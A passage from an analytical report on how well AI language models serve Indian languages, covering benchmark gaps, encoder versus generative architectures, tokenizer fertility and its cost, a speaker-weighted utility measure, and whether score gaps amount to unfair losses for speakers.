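
Newer evidence comes from math scores in the experiment with 10, 20 and 30 percent Indian-language text. The model's GSM8K score rose by 25 to 28 points in Indian languages but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points in English, so it had evidently not become better at arithmetic in general. Most likely, it could already solve many of these problems and learned to do so in more languages, though NVIDIA and AI4Bharat caution that a separate experiment would be needed to confirm this.

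In their test of Malayalam in Latin letters, a model trained on Malayalam in its own script solved 78.5 percent of the problems in that script, but only 30.1 percent when the language was written in Latin letters. A version whose training text included Malayalam in Latin letters solved 73.1 percent of the Latin-letter problems. The two versions differed in other ways too, but the first could clearly do the mathematics and process Malayalam, and the unfamiliar spelling was enough to make it fail on many more problems.

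Sentence pairs and school arithmetic require little factual knowledge, so these results may not carry over to exams. On IndicParam, 18 of the 20 models scored higher on the mixed Sanskrit-English set than on the Sanskrit set. GPT-5 scored 64.6 percent on the mixed set and 54.8 percent on the Sanskrit set. The English wording may have helped the models retrieve relevant knowledge, but the two sets have different questions, so the mixed set may just be easier.

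A direct test would ask a model each IndicParam question in the original language and in a careful English translation. Questions it answered correctly only in English would count as failures to access knowledge it has, while questions it missed in both languages would mostly indicate missing knowledge. Translation would probably not help much with a question about a Maithili poet whom few people have written about in English.

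## Whether architecture, training method or tokenizer explains the gaps

Results from five other models suggest that architecture doesn't explain the 29-point gap on IndicMMLU-Pro between GPT-4o, a generative model, and XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder. Navarasa, Airavata, OpenHathi, TamilLlama and MahaMarathi are also generative, and at roughly 7 billion parameters each, they are more than ten times the size of XLM-RoBERTa. Yet they scored only 10.7 to 12.4 percent, about the score expected from guessing.

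### Generative models that scored like encoders

OpenHathi, Airavata and TamilLlama all come from Meta's Llama-2-7B, a model trained mainly on English. Developers usually trained it further on a modest amount of text in one Indian language, and some then fine-tuned it on instructions. *MILU* compared 13 such adaptations with the original Llama-2. The largest gain was 3.2 and the largest loss 2.6. The results table labels these as percentage differences, which probably means points. If they are relative changes, even the best adaptation gained less than one point.

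The gains of about 3 points also overstate how much the adaptations helped. The comparison was between instruction-tuned models and the chat version of Llama-2, which scored close to chance in Hindi. Airavata scored 28.7 percent in Hindi, 3.1 points above the chat version, which puts the chat version at about 25.6 percent. The same subtraction for OpenHathi puts the ordinary Llama-2 at about 28.6 percent, about the same as Airavata. The researchers suspect that the Indian-language datasets were too small, that the instructions were too similar to one another, and that a popular training method, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, limited what the models could learn.

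It isn't surprising that these models score low on a harder exam. KJ and colleagues compared Airavata's one-token reply with the right answer, so a reply that wasn't a valid letter would presumably have scored zero. Its score of 11.6 percent suggests that it nearly always gave a letter but couldn't identify the right one.

Navarasa's low score on IndicMMLU-Pro is harder to explain. On MILU, where guessing earns 25 percent, Navarasa 2.0 scored 39.9 in Hindi and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.7. On IndicMMLU-Pro, Llama scored 18.6 and Navarasa only 12.4. If Navarasa's chance-corrected score had shrunk between the two tests in the same proportion as Llama's, it would have scored about 21 percent. The MILU test format seems to have lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score, but using the base model's higher MILU score instead still predicts about 17 percent for Navarasa.

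Navarasa also appears to derive from Google's Gemma-7B, which scored 33.7 percent on the English MMLU-Pro in tests by Wang and colleagues. Mistral-7B, a similar model, scored 30.9 percent. The filter used to remove easy questions from the benchmark worked against both models. The researchers ran eight small models, including Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on the original MMLU and dropped any question that more than four of them got right.

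The most likely explanation is that the scoring failed for Navarasa, although this is an inference. KJ and colleagues don't describe how they scored the model or say which version they used, and a smaller or earlier version might have been worse. If Navarasa could really score 20 percent in Hindi, and the scoring program picked a random option whenever it couldn't read a reply, as the English test's program does, a score of 12.4 percent would mean that about 84 percent of the replies were unreadable.

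### Encoders and generative models trained on the same text

A fair test of architecture needs pairs of models that differ in little else. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained six such pairs, called Ettin, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, in *Seq vs Seq*. Both models in a pair had the same number of layers and were trained on the same English text, about 2 trillion tokens. They differed only in their training objective and in whether the model could use later words as well as earlier ones.

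The encoders were better at classifying text. On MNLI, the English original of the sentence-pair tests used for Indian languages, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 percent after fine-tuning, while the generative model with 400 million scored 88.2. The generative models were well ahead on tasks such as recalling a fact without answer options or choosing how a passage continues.

An exam like MMLU-Pro mixes both kinds of task, since it requires knowledge but the model only has to choose from listed answers. The closest match among the Ettin tests is ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 percent on it and the generative model scored 33.6 percent. With roughly 1,200 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

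Weller and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter encoder further to predict the next token. The resulting model scored 37.0 on MMLU, compared with 27.0 for the model that had been generative from the start, but it scored only 18.9 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 32.0. The MMLU column is labelled "CS", so it may cover only computer science, in which case a 10-point lead on so few questions would be weak evidence.

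*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) compared encoder-decoder models, the type IndicBART belongs to, with purely generative ones. It trained all of them to restore hidden stretches of the same web text. The encoder-decoder model beat an ordinary generative model but performed about as well as one with a comparable number of parameters. The researchers concluded that differences between the two designs come more from the training objective than from the architecture.

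None of these experiments used Indian languages or models above 1 billion parameters. Within those limits, architecture alone changes multiple-choice scores by a few points, and the encoder sometimes scores higher.

### Instruction training in an encoder

GPT-4o was trained to follow instructions, which gave it another advantage over the encoders. In this training, developers fine-tune a model on many different tasks, each written as a request with a suitable reply. This mostly teaches the model to use what it already knows, and the method does not require a generative model.

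Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, applied this training to ModernBERT-Large, an English encoder released in 2024. They took 20 million examples from an older instruction collection, keeping only those with a one-token answer, and had the model fill in a blank where the answer belonged. The collection's makers had already removed MMLU from it. At test time, the model also answered by filling in a blank, with the letter of its choice.

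| Model | Type | Parameters | MMLU (chance 25) | MMLU-Pro (chance 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | Encoder | 0.4 billion | 43.1 | 17.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large, same instruction training | Encoder | 0.4 billion | 33.1 | 14.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Generative | 0.36 billion | 35.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Generative | 0.5 billion | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Generative | 1 billion | 45.8 | 22.6 |

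ModernBERT beat both generative models of about its size on both tests. The comparison is a little uneven because other people ran most of the tests on the generative models, but the results make it hard to argue that encoders cannot answer exam questions.

Changes to the instruction training raised the MMLU score by up to six points. Training only on blanked-out answers gave 37.1 percent, and mixing in some ordinary fill-in-the-blank examples raised this to 41.8. The best version, at 43.1, came from a bug that gave the added examples a meaningless label. The result held up when Clavié and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points.

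RoBERTa-Large, which dates from 2019 and was trained on a narrower range of text than ModernBERT, scored 10 points lower on MMLU after the same instruction training. A third encoder, with a modern design but less varied training text, scored 36.7. Clavié and colleagues therefore credit ModernBERT's results mainly to its training data, and less to its design.

RoBERTa's result also helps estimate how much bad scoring lowered the encoders' results on IndicMMLU-Pro. XLM-RoBERTa is the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa, and its larger version is a similar size. RoBERTa scores 14.5 percent on MMLU-Pro in English after instruction training, so XLM-RoBERTa would probably not do much better in Hindi or Kannada. Its actual average was 12.5 percent. Proper training and scoring might have added 2 or 3 points, leaving GPT-4o's lead at 26 or 27 points.

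Instruction training doesn't always raise scores, either. On *MILU*, the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 52.1 percent and the instruction-tuned version 42.6. The English score also fell, from 69.8 to 63.6. The test gave these models five worked examples and compared the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. This format favors models trained to continue text over those trained to hold a conversation.

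### How a tokenizer splits Indian scripts

The tokenizer is the other part of a model that works better for some languages than others. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. After enough merges, common words become single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into small pieces.

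Indian scripts start at a disadvantage because an English letter takes one byte and a character in Devanagari, Tamil or Odia takes three. The Hindi sentence भारत एक देश है ("India is a country") has four words and 11 characters, counting vowel signs, and takes 36 bytes with its three spaces. A tokenizer with no Hindi in its vocabulary would produce 36 tokens, one for each byte, which is a fertility of 9 tokens per word. A tokenizer with all four words in its vocabulary would produce four tokens, a fertility of 1.

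Real tokenizers cover almost this whole range. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a six-word Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". Shravan's tokenizer, built for Indian scripts, needs 21 tokens for it. The one used by Mistral's Nemo model and Sarvam-M needs 99, because its vocabulary of 131,072 tokens includes none in the Odia script. Sarvam-M comes from an Indian company but kept Mistral's vocabulary.

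A tokenizer can also do badly because of a poor rule for dividing text before merging starts. GPT-2's rule doesn't count vowel signs as letters, so it cuts Indian words apart wherever one occurs, and no later merge can rejoin them. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) compared tokenizers trained on the same text with GPT-2's rule and with the newer one from Llama 4. The newer rule cut fertility from 3.47 to 1.36 in Hindi and from 6.53 to 2.07 in Tamil. The old rule may explain a disappointing result in *HindiLLM* (2024), whose developers trained a tokenizer specially for Hindi. It turned a 100-word paragraph into 345 tokens, a fertility of 3.45. GPT-2's own tokenizer needed 785 tokens, but a good general tokenizer today needs far fewer than 345.

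Shravan measured fertility on the same 2,009 sentences in English and 11 Indian languages. The table gives some of the results.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Average of 11 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | 1.24 | 1.64 | 3.12 | 4.13 | 2.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
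| Sarvam-M | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.92 | 7.61 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 13.60 | 9.36 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 12.28 | 16.78 | 10.43 |

The tokenizers all handle English about equally well, but for Odia the worst uses nine times as many tokens as the best. Even a fairly good tokenizer can handle smaller languages badly. On different text, Rana and colleagues found that GPT-OSS uses 2.0 tokens per word in Maithili, 3.2 in Bodo and 13.0 in Santali, the only one of the three not written in Devanagari.

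Fertility is less reliable for comparing one Indian language with another, because words differ in length. Tamil attaches endings where English uses separate words, so "in the school" is a single word, *palliyil*. The tokenizers in *BHARATI* (2026) average 1.04 tokens per word in Hindi and 2.62 in Tamil, but most of that gap comes from Tamil's longer words. In a large collection of web text that Shravan used, the average word takes up 24 bytes in Tamil and 13 in Hindi. His tokenizer uses 3.1 tokens per word in Tamil and 1.6 in Hindi, yet each token covers nearly the same amount of text, 7.7 bytes in Tamil and 8.0 in Hindi.

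### What extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so text that needs more tokens costs more to process. The English version of Shravan's Odia sentence has eight words, or about 10 tokens at Sarvam-M's usual English rate. The Odia version takes 99, so at the same price per token it would cost about ten times as much. With Shravan's tokenizer it would cost about twice as much. Petrov and colleagues and Ahia and colleagues both pointed out such inequalities in 2023, and Shravan cites them as background.

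The same arithmetic applies to context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A context of 100,000 tokens holds about 80,000 words of English. In Odia, it holds about 51,000 words with Sarvam-30B's tokenizer, 15,000 with GPT-OSS's and 5,500 with Sarvam-M's.

Replies also take longer when text is split into more tokens, since a generative model writes one token at a time. Rana and colleagues built a tokenizer for 22 Indian languages and compared two otherwise identical models with 1 billion parameters, one using their tokenizer and one using Llama 4's. They report that the model with their tokenizer produced output 44 percent faster. They give the speeds in tokens per second. Splitting text into fewer tokens should not by itself change that rate, so they may have converted the figures to a common unit of text. Both models took about 19 milliseconds to produce the first token.

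Developers can lower fertility in Indian languages without giving up much elsewhere. Shravan started from OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, removed tokens for scripts he didn't need, such as Chinese and Cyrillic, and replaced 2,372 rarely used tokens with pieces of Indian words. English fertility hardly changed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), published in October, reports a cut in average fertility across eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. The developers also tried a larger extension with 64,000 additional entries. It shortened the text further but required a second table of embeddings and made one language worse, so they left it out.

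### Whether a better tokenizer makes a model more accurate

GPT-4o's scores on IndicMMLU-Pro seem at first to show a strong tokenizer effect. GPT-OSS's tokenizer has the same structure as o200k_base, which Shravan uses as a stand-in for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Across the nine languages, GPT-4o's accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.85 with the GPT-OSS tokenizer's fertility (tokens per word) in Rana and colleagues' tests, so GPT-4o tends to do worse in languages whose words break into more tokens. Fertility also accounts for Tamil, whose score fits poorly with its rank by amount of web text.

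This is still weak evidence that the tokenizer lowers accuracy. A language with little text gets both fewer tokens in the vocabulary and less training, so high fertility (many tokens per word) and low accuracy would occur together even if the tokenizer did no harm. Tamil and Kannada have high fertility partly because their words are long, and long words may also be harder for the program that translated the questions.

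Comparisons between models, however, are evidence against a tokenizer effect. Qwen3 uses more than three times as many tokens per word as Gemma 3 in Indian languages, but on the instruction-following test by Jayakumar and colleagues, Qwen3 14B was only 2.5 points behind Gemma 3 12B in those languages. Llama 3.1 uses only slightly more tokens per word than Qwen3, yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 24 points lower than Qwen3 8B. These models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't rule out a tokenizer effect, but it does show that a model can do well in Indian languages even when its tokenizer splits words into many pieces.

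The two models in the speed test are better evidence, because Rana and colleagues trained them on the same data with the same amount of computation. About a fifth of the data was in Indian languages. The new tokenizer cut fertility from 1.83 to 1.23 in Hindi, from 5.87 to 2.12 in Tamil and from 10.51 to 1.65 in Odia.

| Test | Llama 4 tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (chance 50) | 54.4 | 55.6 |
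| Judging sentiment (chance 50) | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| Sentence pairs (chance 33) | 34.7 | 34.6 |
| MILU (chance 25) | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| Average of seven Indian-language tests | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| Average of nine English tests | 27.9 | 27.9 |

The model that used far fewer tokens scored 0.6 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. But both models scored close to random guessing on all four Indian-language tests listed, so they could hardly have shown a benefit even if there was one. The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement at this model size but provides little evidence about larger models.

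The same researchers also replaced the tokenizer of a finished model, Llama-3.2-1B. Where a new token had no equivalent in the old vocabulary, they gave it the average embedding of the old tokens that spelled it. They then trained only the embeddings and the output layer, on 40 billion tokens. Accuracy was well above chance on only one test, sentiment, where it was 85 percent with the new tokenizer and 82 percent with the original. On recognizing paraphrases, it was 53 percent with the new tokenizer and 57 percent with the original. The new tokenizer used fewer tokens, and average accuracy over four Indian-language tests was almost unchanged, at 57 percent compared with 58 percent for the original.

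A poor tokenizer can still lower a score indirectly when a test or a model limits the number of tokens. The first IndicBERT was trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, and Maheshwari and colleagues limited open-weight models' replies to 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 splits Odia into so many tokens that 50 of them make only three words. A model that began with an explanation in Odia would be cut off before giving its answer, though the limit wouldn't affect one that replied with only a letter.

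## From test scores to language inequality

Test scores measure how well a model answers a set of questions, while language inequality concerns the people who use the model. Inferring inequality from scores therefore requires evidence that the scores reflect the model's abilities, that they matter to its users, and that those users can't easily work around the model's weaknesses.

### Four kinds of inequality

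| Kind | What differs between speakers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right | Llama-3.1-8B scored 45 percent in English and 20.5 in Hindi on the same questions |
| Cost | The money or time that the same task takes | One tokenizer turns an Odia sentence into about ten times as many tokens as its English version |
| Access | Whether a person can use the system at all | Someone who reads only Santali has an app that works only in Hindi and English |
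| Benefit | How much better off a person is afterwards | A chatbot recommends a bank loan to someone who has no bank account |

How well a model handles a language does not always determine whether speakers of that language benefit from AI. A Tamil-speaking engineer who is happy to write in English may lose nothing if a model's Tamil is poor, and a farmer without an internet connection can't use the model however good its Tamil is. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they would need to use AI. Language is at most a small part of the cause of this unequal access.

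### Six classes of language

Before chatbots became common, researchers mostly compared languages by how much data was available for building systems. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* using two counts. They used the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate how much plain text a language had, and the number of entries in two large catalogues to estimate how many labelled datasets it had, in which people have marked the right answers.

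| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Indian examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Gondi, Mundari |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Assamese |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Konkani |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Tamil, Marathi |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Hindi, Bengali |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | None (English and French are here) |

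The Indian examples come from slides by ACM IKDD, an Indian data-science group. The slides put Bengali in class 4, but a chart by Joshi and colleagues puts it in class 3. The count of 28 languages in class 3 is inferred from the percentage in the paper.

KJ and colleagues cite these classes to show how far Indian languages lag, but they write that 28 percent of languages are "winners". The correct figure is 0.28 percent, or seven languages.

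The classes describe the resources developers had in 2020. A language in a low class is likely to be poorly served, but only testing systems in that language can show whether it is.

### Weighting usefulness by speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure of how well a technology meets the world's demand for it. It has two ingredients. The utility of a system in language *l* is its performance divided by the best possible performance:

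u_l = performance in l / maximum performance

The demand for language *l* depends on its number of speakers, n_l, and on an exponent τ between 0 and 1:

d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

The measure multiplies the two and adds up the results:

M_τ = sum over all languages of d_l × u_l

With τ = 1, each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers. With τ = 0, every language counts the same, so Punjabi counts as much as Hindi. A result of 1 would mean perfect technology in every language.

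The table applies the formula to GPT-4o's nine scores on IndicMMLU-Pro, using mother-tongue speaker counts from India's 2011 census. The maximum accuracy is 100 percent, so a score of 44.8 percent is a utility of 0.448.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Utility | Share of speakers | Contribution, by speakers | Contribution, languages equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528.3 | 0.448 | 0.507 | 0.2272 | 0.0498 |
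| Bengali | 97.2 | 0.444 | 0.093 | 0.0414 | 0.0493 |
| Marathi | 83.0 | 0.422 | 0.080 | 0.0336 | 0.0469 |
| Telugu | 81.1 | 0.413 | 0.078 | 0.0322 | 0.0459 |
| Tamil | 69.0 | 0.385 | 0.066 | 0.0255 | 0.0427 |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | 0.418 | 0.053 | 0.0223 | 0.0464 |
| Urdu | 50.8 | 0.442 | 0.049 | 0.0215 | 0.0491 |
| Kannada | 43.7 | 0.390 | 0.042 | 0.0163 | 0.0433 |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | 0.406 | 0.032 | 0.0129 | 0.0451 |
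| Total | 1,041.7 | – | 1.000 | 0.433 | 0.419 |

The speaker-weighted result is slightly higher because GPT-4o scores highest in Hindi, which has half of all the speakers. Counting only the 322 million people who named Hindi itself as their mother tongue lowers the result to 0.429.

The choice of languages matters much more. India has 22 scheduled languages, and KJ and colleagues left out 13 of them. If those 13 are assigned a utility of zero, the speaker-weighted result falls to about 0.385 and the equal-weighted one to 0.171. Blasi and colleagues' results show the same effect, with very low equal-weighted scores for tasks that researchers had tested in only 15 or 17 languages. Zero is too low for GPT-4o, which can certainly answer some questions in Odia. But leaving out the untested languages makes the results too high, since they include the ones with the least text.

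M is an average, so it can rise while inequality gets worse. If GPT-4o gained ten points in Hindi alone, speaker-weighted M would rise by 0.051 and the gap between Hindi and Tamil would grow from 6.3 points to 16.3. If it gained those ten points in Tamil instead, the gap would close, but M would rise by only 0.007.

For tasks with no known maximum score, Blasi and colleagues use another version of utility that divides each language's score by the score in the best language. This version would be a bad choice here. With languages counted equally, it would give GPT-4o 0.93 and XLM-RoBERTa 0.95, because XLM-RoBERTa performs about equally badly in all nine languages.

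### From a gap to an unfair loss

The case for language inequality needs five premises:

1. Scores differ between languages on comparable questions.
2. The difference lies in the model and not in the test.
3. Exam accuracy tracks how useful the model is to speakers.
4. Speakers bear the loss, and do not simply avoid it by using English, mixed language or translation.
5. The loss is avoidable or unfair.

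GPT-4o's lead over XLM-RoBERTa in Hindi doesn't support claims about language inequality. The gap is between two models in one language, so it doesn't show a difference between languages, let alone whether a model or a translation caused one. It also doesn't show what Hindi speakers use AI for or what else they could use. They can avoid XLM-RoBERTa's lower performance by choosing GPT-4o. An old encoder's poor exam score isn't unfair to Hindi speakers, especially if the encoder does just as badly in English.

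Higher scores in newer models don't necessarily mean less inequality between languages either. Suppose an older model scores 50 in English and 35 in Hindi, and a newer one scores 75 and 60. The Hindi score has risen by 25 points but is still 15 points below the English one. In the Blasi measure, adding ten points to every language's score raises the result by 0.10 whatever the value of τ, but leaves the gaps between languages unchanged.

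### Premise 1: scores differ on comparable questions

This premise is the easiest to support. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) averaged 15 models' scores on the translated test MMLU-ProX by region. The models averaged 64.6 percent in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 percent in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 percent in five African languages.

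The strongest models have nearly closed the gap in Hindi and Bengali on translated MMLU, which is the best reason to doubt the premise. But many people use smaller and cheaper models, whose scores drop more, and even GPT-5 followed instructions less reliably in Indian languages than in English. The premise holds for most models and most languages, but whether it holds for a frontier model in Hindi depends on the task.

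### Premise 2: the difference lies in the model

Translation errors and faulty scoring programs alone can produce a gap of several points, as they did on the mathematics test that Peter and colleagues repaired. A gap of that size therefore proves little until someone has checked the test.

A very strong model's score is a partial check on whether the test questions are sound. If the Hindi version of Global-MMLU contained many questions that nobody could answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would lose points on them too, but its Hindi score is within a point of its English score. Claude Haiku 5.5's drop from English to Hindi is several times as large as Fable's, and unanswerable questions can't explain most of it.

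The check isn't perfect, because Fable may infer what a garbled question was meant to ask, or may have memorized the English original, which has been public since 2020. In either case, a bad translation would lower only the weaker model's score. But real users also write unclear sentences, so a model that can handle only tidy Hindi still has a weakness.

This premise is well supported for large gaps, such as the 25 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost in Hindi on MMLU-ProX. It remains doubtful for the 6-point gap between GPT-4o's Hindi and Tamil scores, because no model did well enough to show that the Tamil questions were sound.

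### Premise 3: exam accuracy tracks usefulness

Blasi and colleagues caution that a system's measured performance may have a complex, non-linear relation to its "true" utility. People are more likely to ask a chatbot about a loan or a sick child than about which part of an embryo the hyoid bone develops from.

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues tested models on everyday questions of this kind. The team came from Microsoft, the Indian data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in AI. They first interviewed 14 civil society organisations about what people in India want to know. Paid native speakers then wrote questions from their own lives about health, law, education and finance, and reviewers rejected any that sounded like exam questions. One Kannada speaker with diabetes asked how to control it without tablets.

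The result was 23,785 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 models. In one task, they rated a single answer from 1 to 3 on its content, its language, how far they would trust it, and how well it reflected local conditions. For content, an answer with no problems got 3, an answer with one problem got 2, and anything worse got 1. In the other task, they chose the better of two answers. Four language models also judged the answers, in more than a million automated evaluations.

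| Who judged, and how | Top model | GPT-5's position |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, 2.68 | Last of 14, about 2.43 |
| Native speakers, choosing between two | Gemma 3 27B | Second |
| AI judges, one answer at a time | GPT-5, 2.78 | First |
| AI judges, choosing between two | GPT-5 | First |

These results make it hard to infer a model's usefulness from its test scores. GPT-5 beat Gemma 3 27B by nearly 8 points on IndicParam and by about 13 points on the instruction-following test, but native speakers placed Gemma ahead of GPT-5 in both kinds of comparison.

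The raters' complaints help explain this. The raters found GPT-5's answers wordy, full of jargon and abbreviations, and short on advice that someone in India could act on. When a worker whose contract didn't state a salary asked what to do about low pay, GPT-5 suggested raising it with human resources, or resigning and claiming unpaid wages. The raters thought this advice didn't sufficiently consider how few options the worker had.

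The ratings don't directly measure usefulness either. The raters were not doctors or lawyers, and in a pilot study they had found it hard to judge whether answers were factually correct, so Bhat and colleagues asked them about trust instead. A wrong answer in plain Kannada could be rated above a correct one in difficult Kannada, even though a person who followed the wrong answer would be worse off.

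GPT-5's last place may also depend on the rating method. Bhat and colleagues describe a "GPT-5 paradox", in which AI judges rate the model highly and people don't. But when the same pool of native speakers could compare answers side by side, they ranked it second overall and first in Kannada and Telugu, so the disagreement is partly between two ways of collecting human ratings.

*Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, found less conflict between human judgments and exam scores. It collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages, and GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B did best in most of them. Human judgments also match exam scores for very weak models. Aya Expanse 32B, which officially supports only Hindi and English among the Samiksha languages, came last when people chose between two answers, and did poorly for its size on IndicParam.

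Some of the failures in Samiksha have little to do with knowledge of a language. Several models answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, a mistake a model could make even if it scored 99 percent on MMLU translated into Bengali. When asked about paying an electricity bill online, one model recommended the Bangladeshi payment services bKash and Nagad instead of Indian ones. Another applied Bangladeshi labour law to a question about paid leave for training. The prompts gave no location, so the guess was reasonable, but an Indian user could not use the answers.

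Eleven specialists from civil society organisations raised similar problems in workshops. Those in finance said the models answered as if people understood financial terms and had access to a bank, although many poorer women in villages and small towns borrow informally. One from Nagaland, in the north-east, said the models recommended digital careers, but young people there often hoped to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work. Health workers warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened patients might choose the remedy and delay treatment.

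We also learn almost nothing from multiple-choice exams about how models handle security risks such as fraud. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan of AI4Bharat asks whether popular models would recognise the frauds common in India, which often involve instant payments, one-time passwords or national identity numbers.

Exam scores can therefore overstate or understate the differences that matter to users. A five-point gap may make no difference to most users, and a gap of less than one point may hide a serious difference in how well the advice suits them.

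Native speakers gave answers in Hindi an average rating of 2.65 and answers in Indian English 2.61. The AI judges reversed the order, giving English 2.74 and Hindi 2.60. The human ratings are weak evidence that Hindi speakers get slightly better service than exams suggest, because each language had its own questions and raters, and the Hindi raters may have been more generous.

The same problem affects the result for Tamil, where raters called both answers bad in 39 percent of comparisons, compared with 24 percent overall. Such figures would be easier to interpret if the same bilingual raters judged the same questions in two languages.

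Comparisons within a language are safer. The best and worst models were 0.73 points apart in Assamese but only 0.17 apart in Kannada, so choosing a good model apparently matters much more to an Assamese speaker than to a Kannada speaker. Assamese is in class 1 of Joshi's classification, the lowest class of any language in the study.

*Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) describes a platform that could add evidence from a wider public. Users type or speak a prompt in any mixture of languages, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The platform ranks the models by fitting the votes with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength s and estimates the chance that A beats B as s_A / (s_A + s_B). A model twice as strong as another should win two thirds of their contests.

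AI4Bharat launched the platform in November 2025 and promised a public leaderboard once it had enough votes. No ranking seems to have appeared yet. When one does, it will show which models people prefer in Tamil, but not whether Tamil speakers fare worse than English speakers. Each model's strength is measured relative to the other models in the same contests, so improving every model's Tamil equally would leave the Tamil ranking unchanged.

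### Premise 4: speakers bear the loss

Many people in India speak more than one language, so they may be able to avoid a model's weakness in one of them. How much they still lose depends on what switching costs them. Let a be the model's usefulness in English, b its usefulness in the person's own language, and c the trouble that English causes this person, in the same units. Someone who picks the better option gets whichever is larger, b or a − c. Compared with a person at ease in English, the loss is

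loss = the smaller of (a − b) and c

Suppose a is 80 and b is 60. An engineer for whom English is a minor nuisance (c = 2) loses 2. A shopkeeper who reads English slowly (c = 12) loses 12. A person with no English loses the full gap of 20. The loss from the same model can thus be trivial for one Tamil speaker and large for another, and it will usually be largest for those with the least schooling.

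Translation can introduce errors, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found that a model that does well on Malayalam script may do much worse when people type the language in Latin letters.

Daepp and Slaughter studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 people per country and included only those with at least five conversations.

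In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mainly wrote in English was generally below the share of the population that knows English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, it was generally above it. This fits the idea that people switch to English when models work badly in their own language.

It also fits a less comfortable explanation, which is that the first people to use a chatbot regularly are often students and professionals, who know more English than their neighbours. If so, the conversations were in English because few people without English were using the chatbot, not because users were avoiding the loss. The study can't separate these explanations, and Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim.

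They also compared how often people used each language with how well models handled it. Languages with an average MMLU-ProX score below about 65 were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that, higher-scoring languages were used more.

The sampling method weakens this result for a country like India. Because the sample was limited to 250 people per country, India supplied less than half a percent of it, despite its population. If half the sample mainly used English, a language spoken in only one country could hardly appear more than a hundredth as often as English, even if everyone sampled there used it and it worked perfectly. Hindi is close to being such a language. Spanish and French had an advantage because they are spoken in many countries.

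*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use across 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language has little digital text, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. Most of that difference reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. Adjusting for these factors reduces the estimated gap to 2.1 percentage points.

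They describe this as about 20 percent lower use. More exactly, use in these countries is 10.0 percent and would be 12.1 percent without the language handicap. That would be a 21 percent increase, which means current use is about 17 percent lower than it would otherwise be.

The estimate is plausible but fragile. Misra and colleagues calculated it four ways, and two of the four uncertainty ranges include zero. The weighting also leaves the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. Some labels look wrong, too. The paper lists Indonesian as having a moderate amount of text, but its country table counts Indonesia among those whose language has little.

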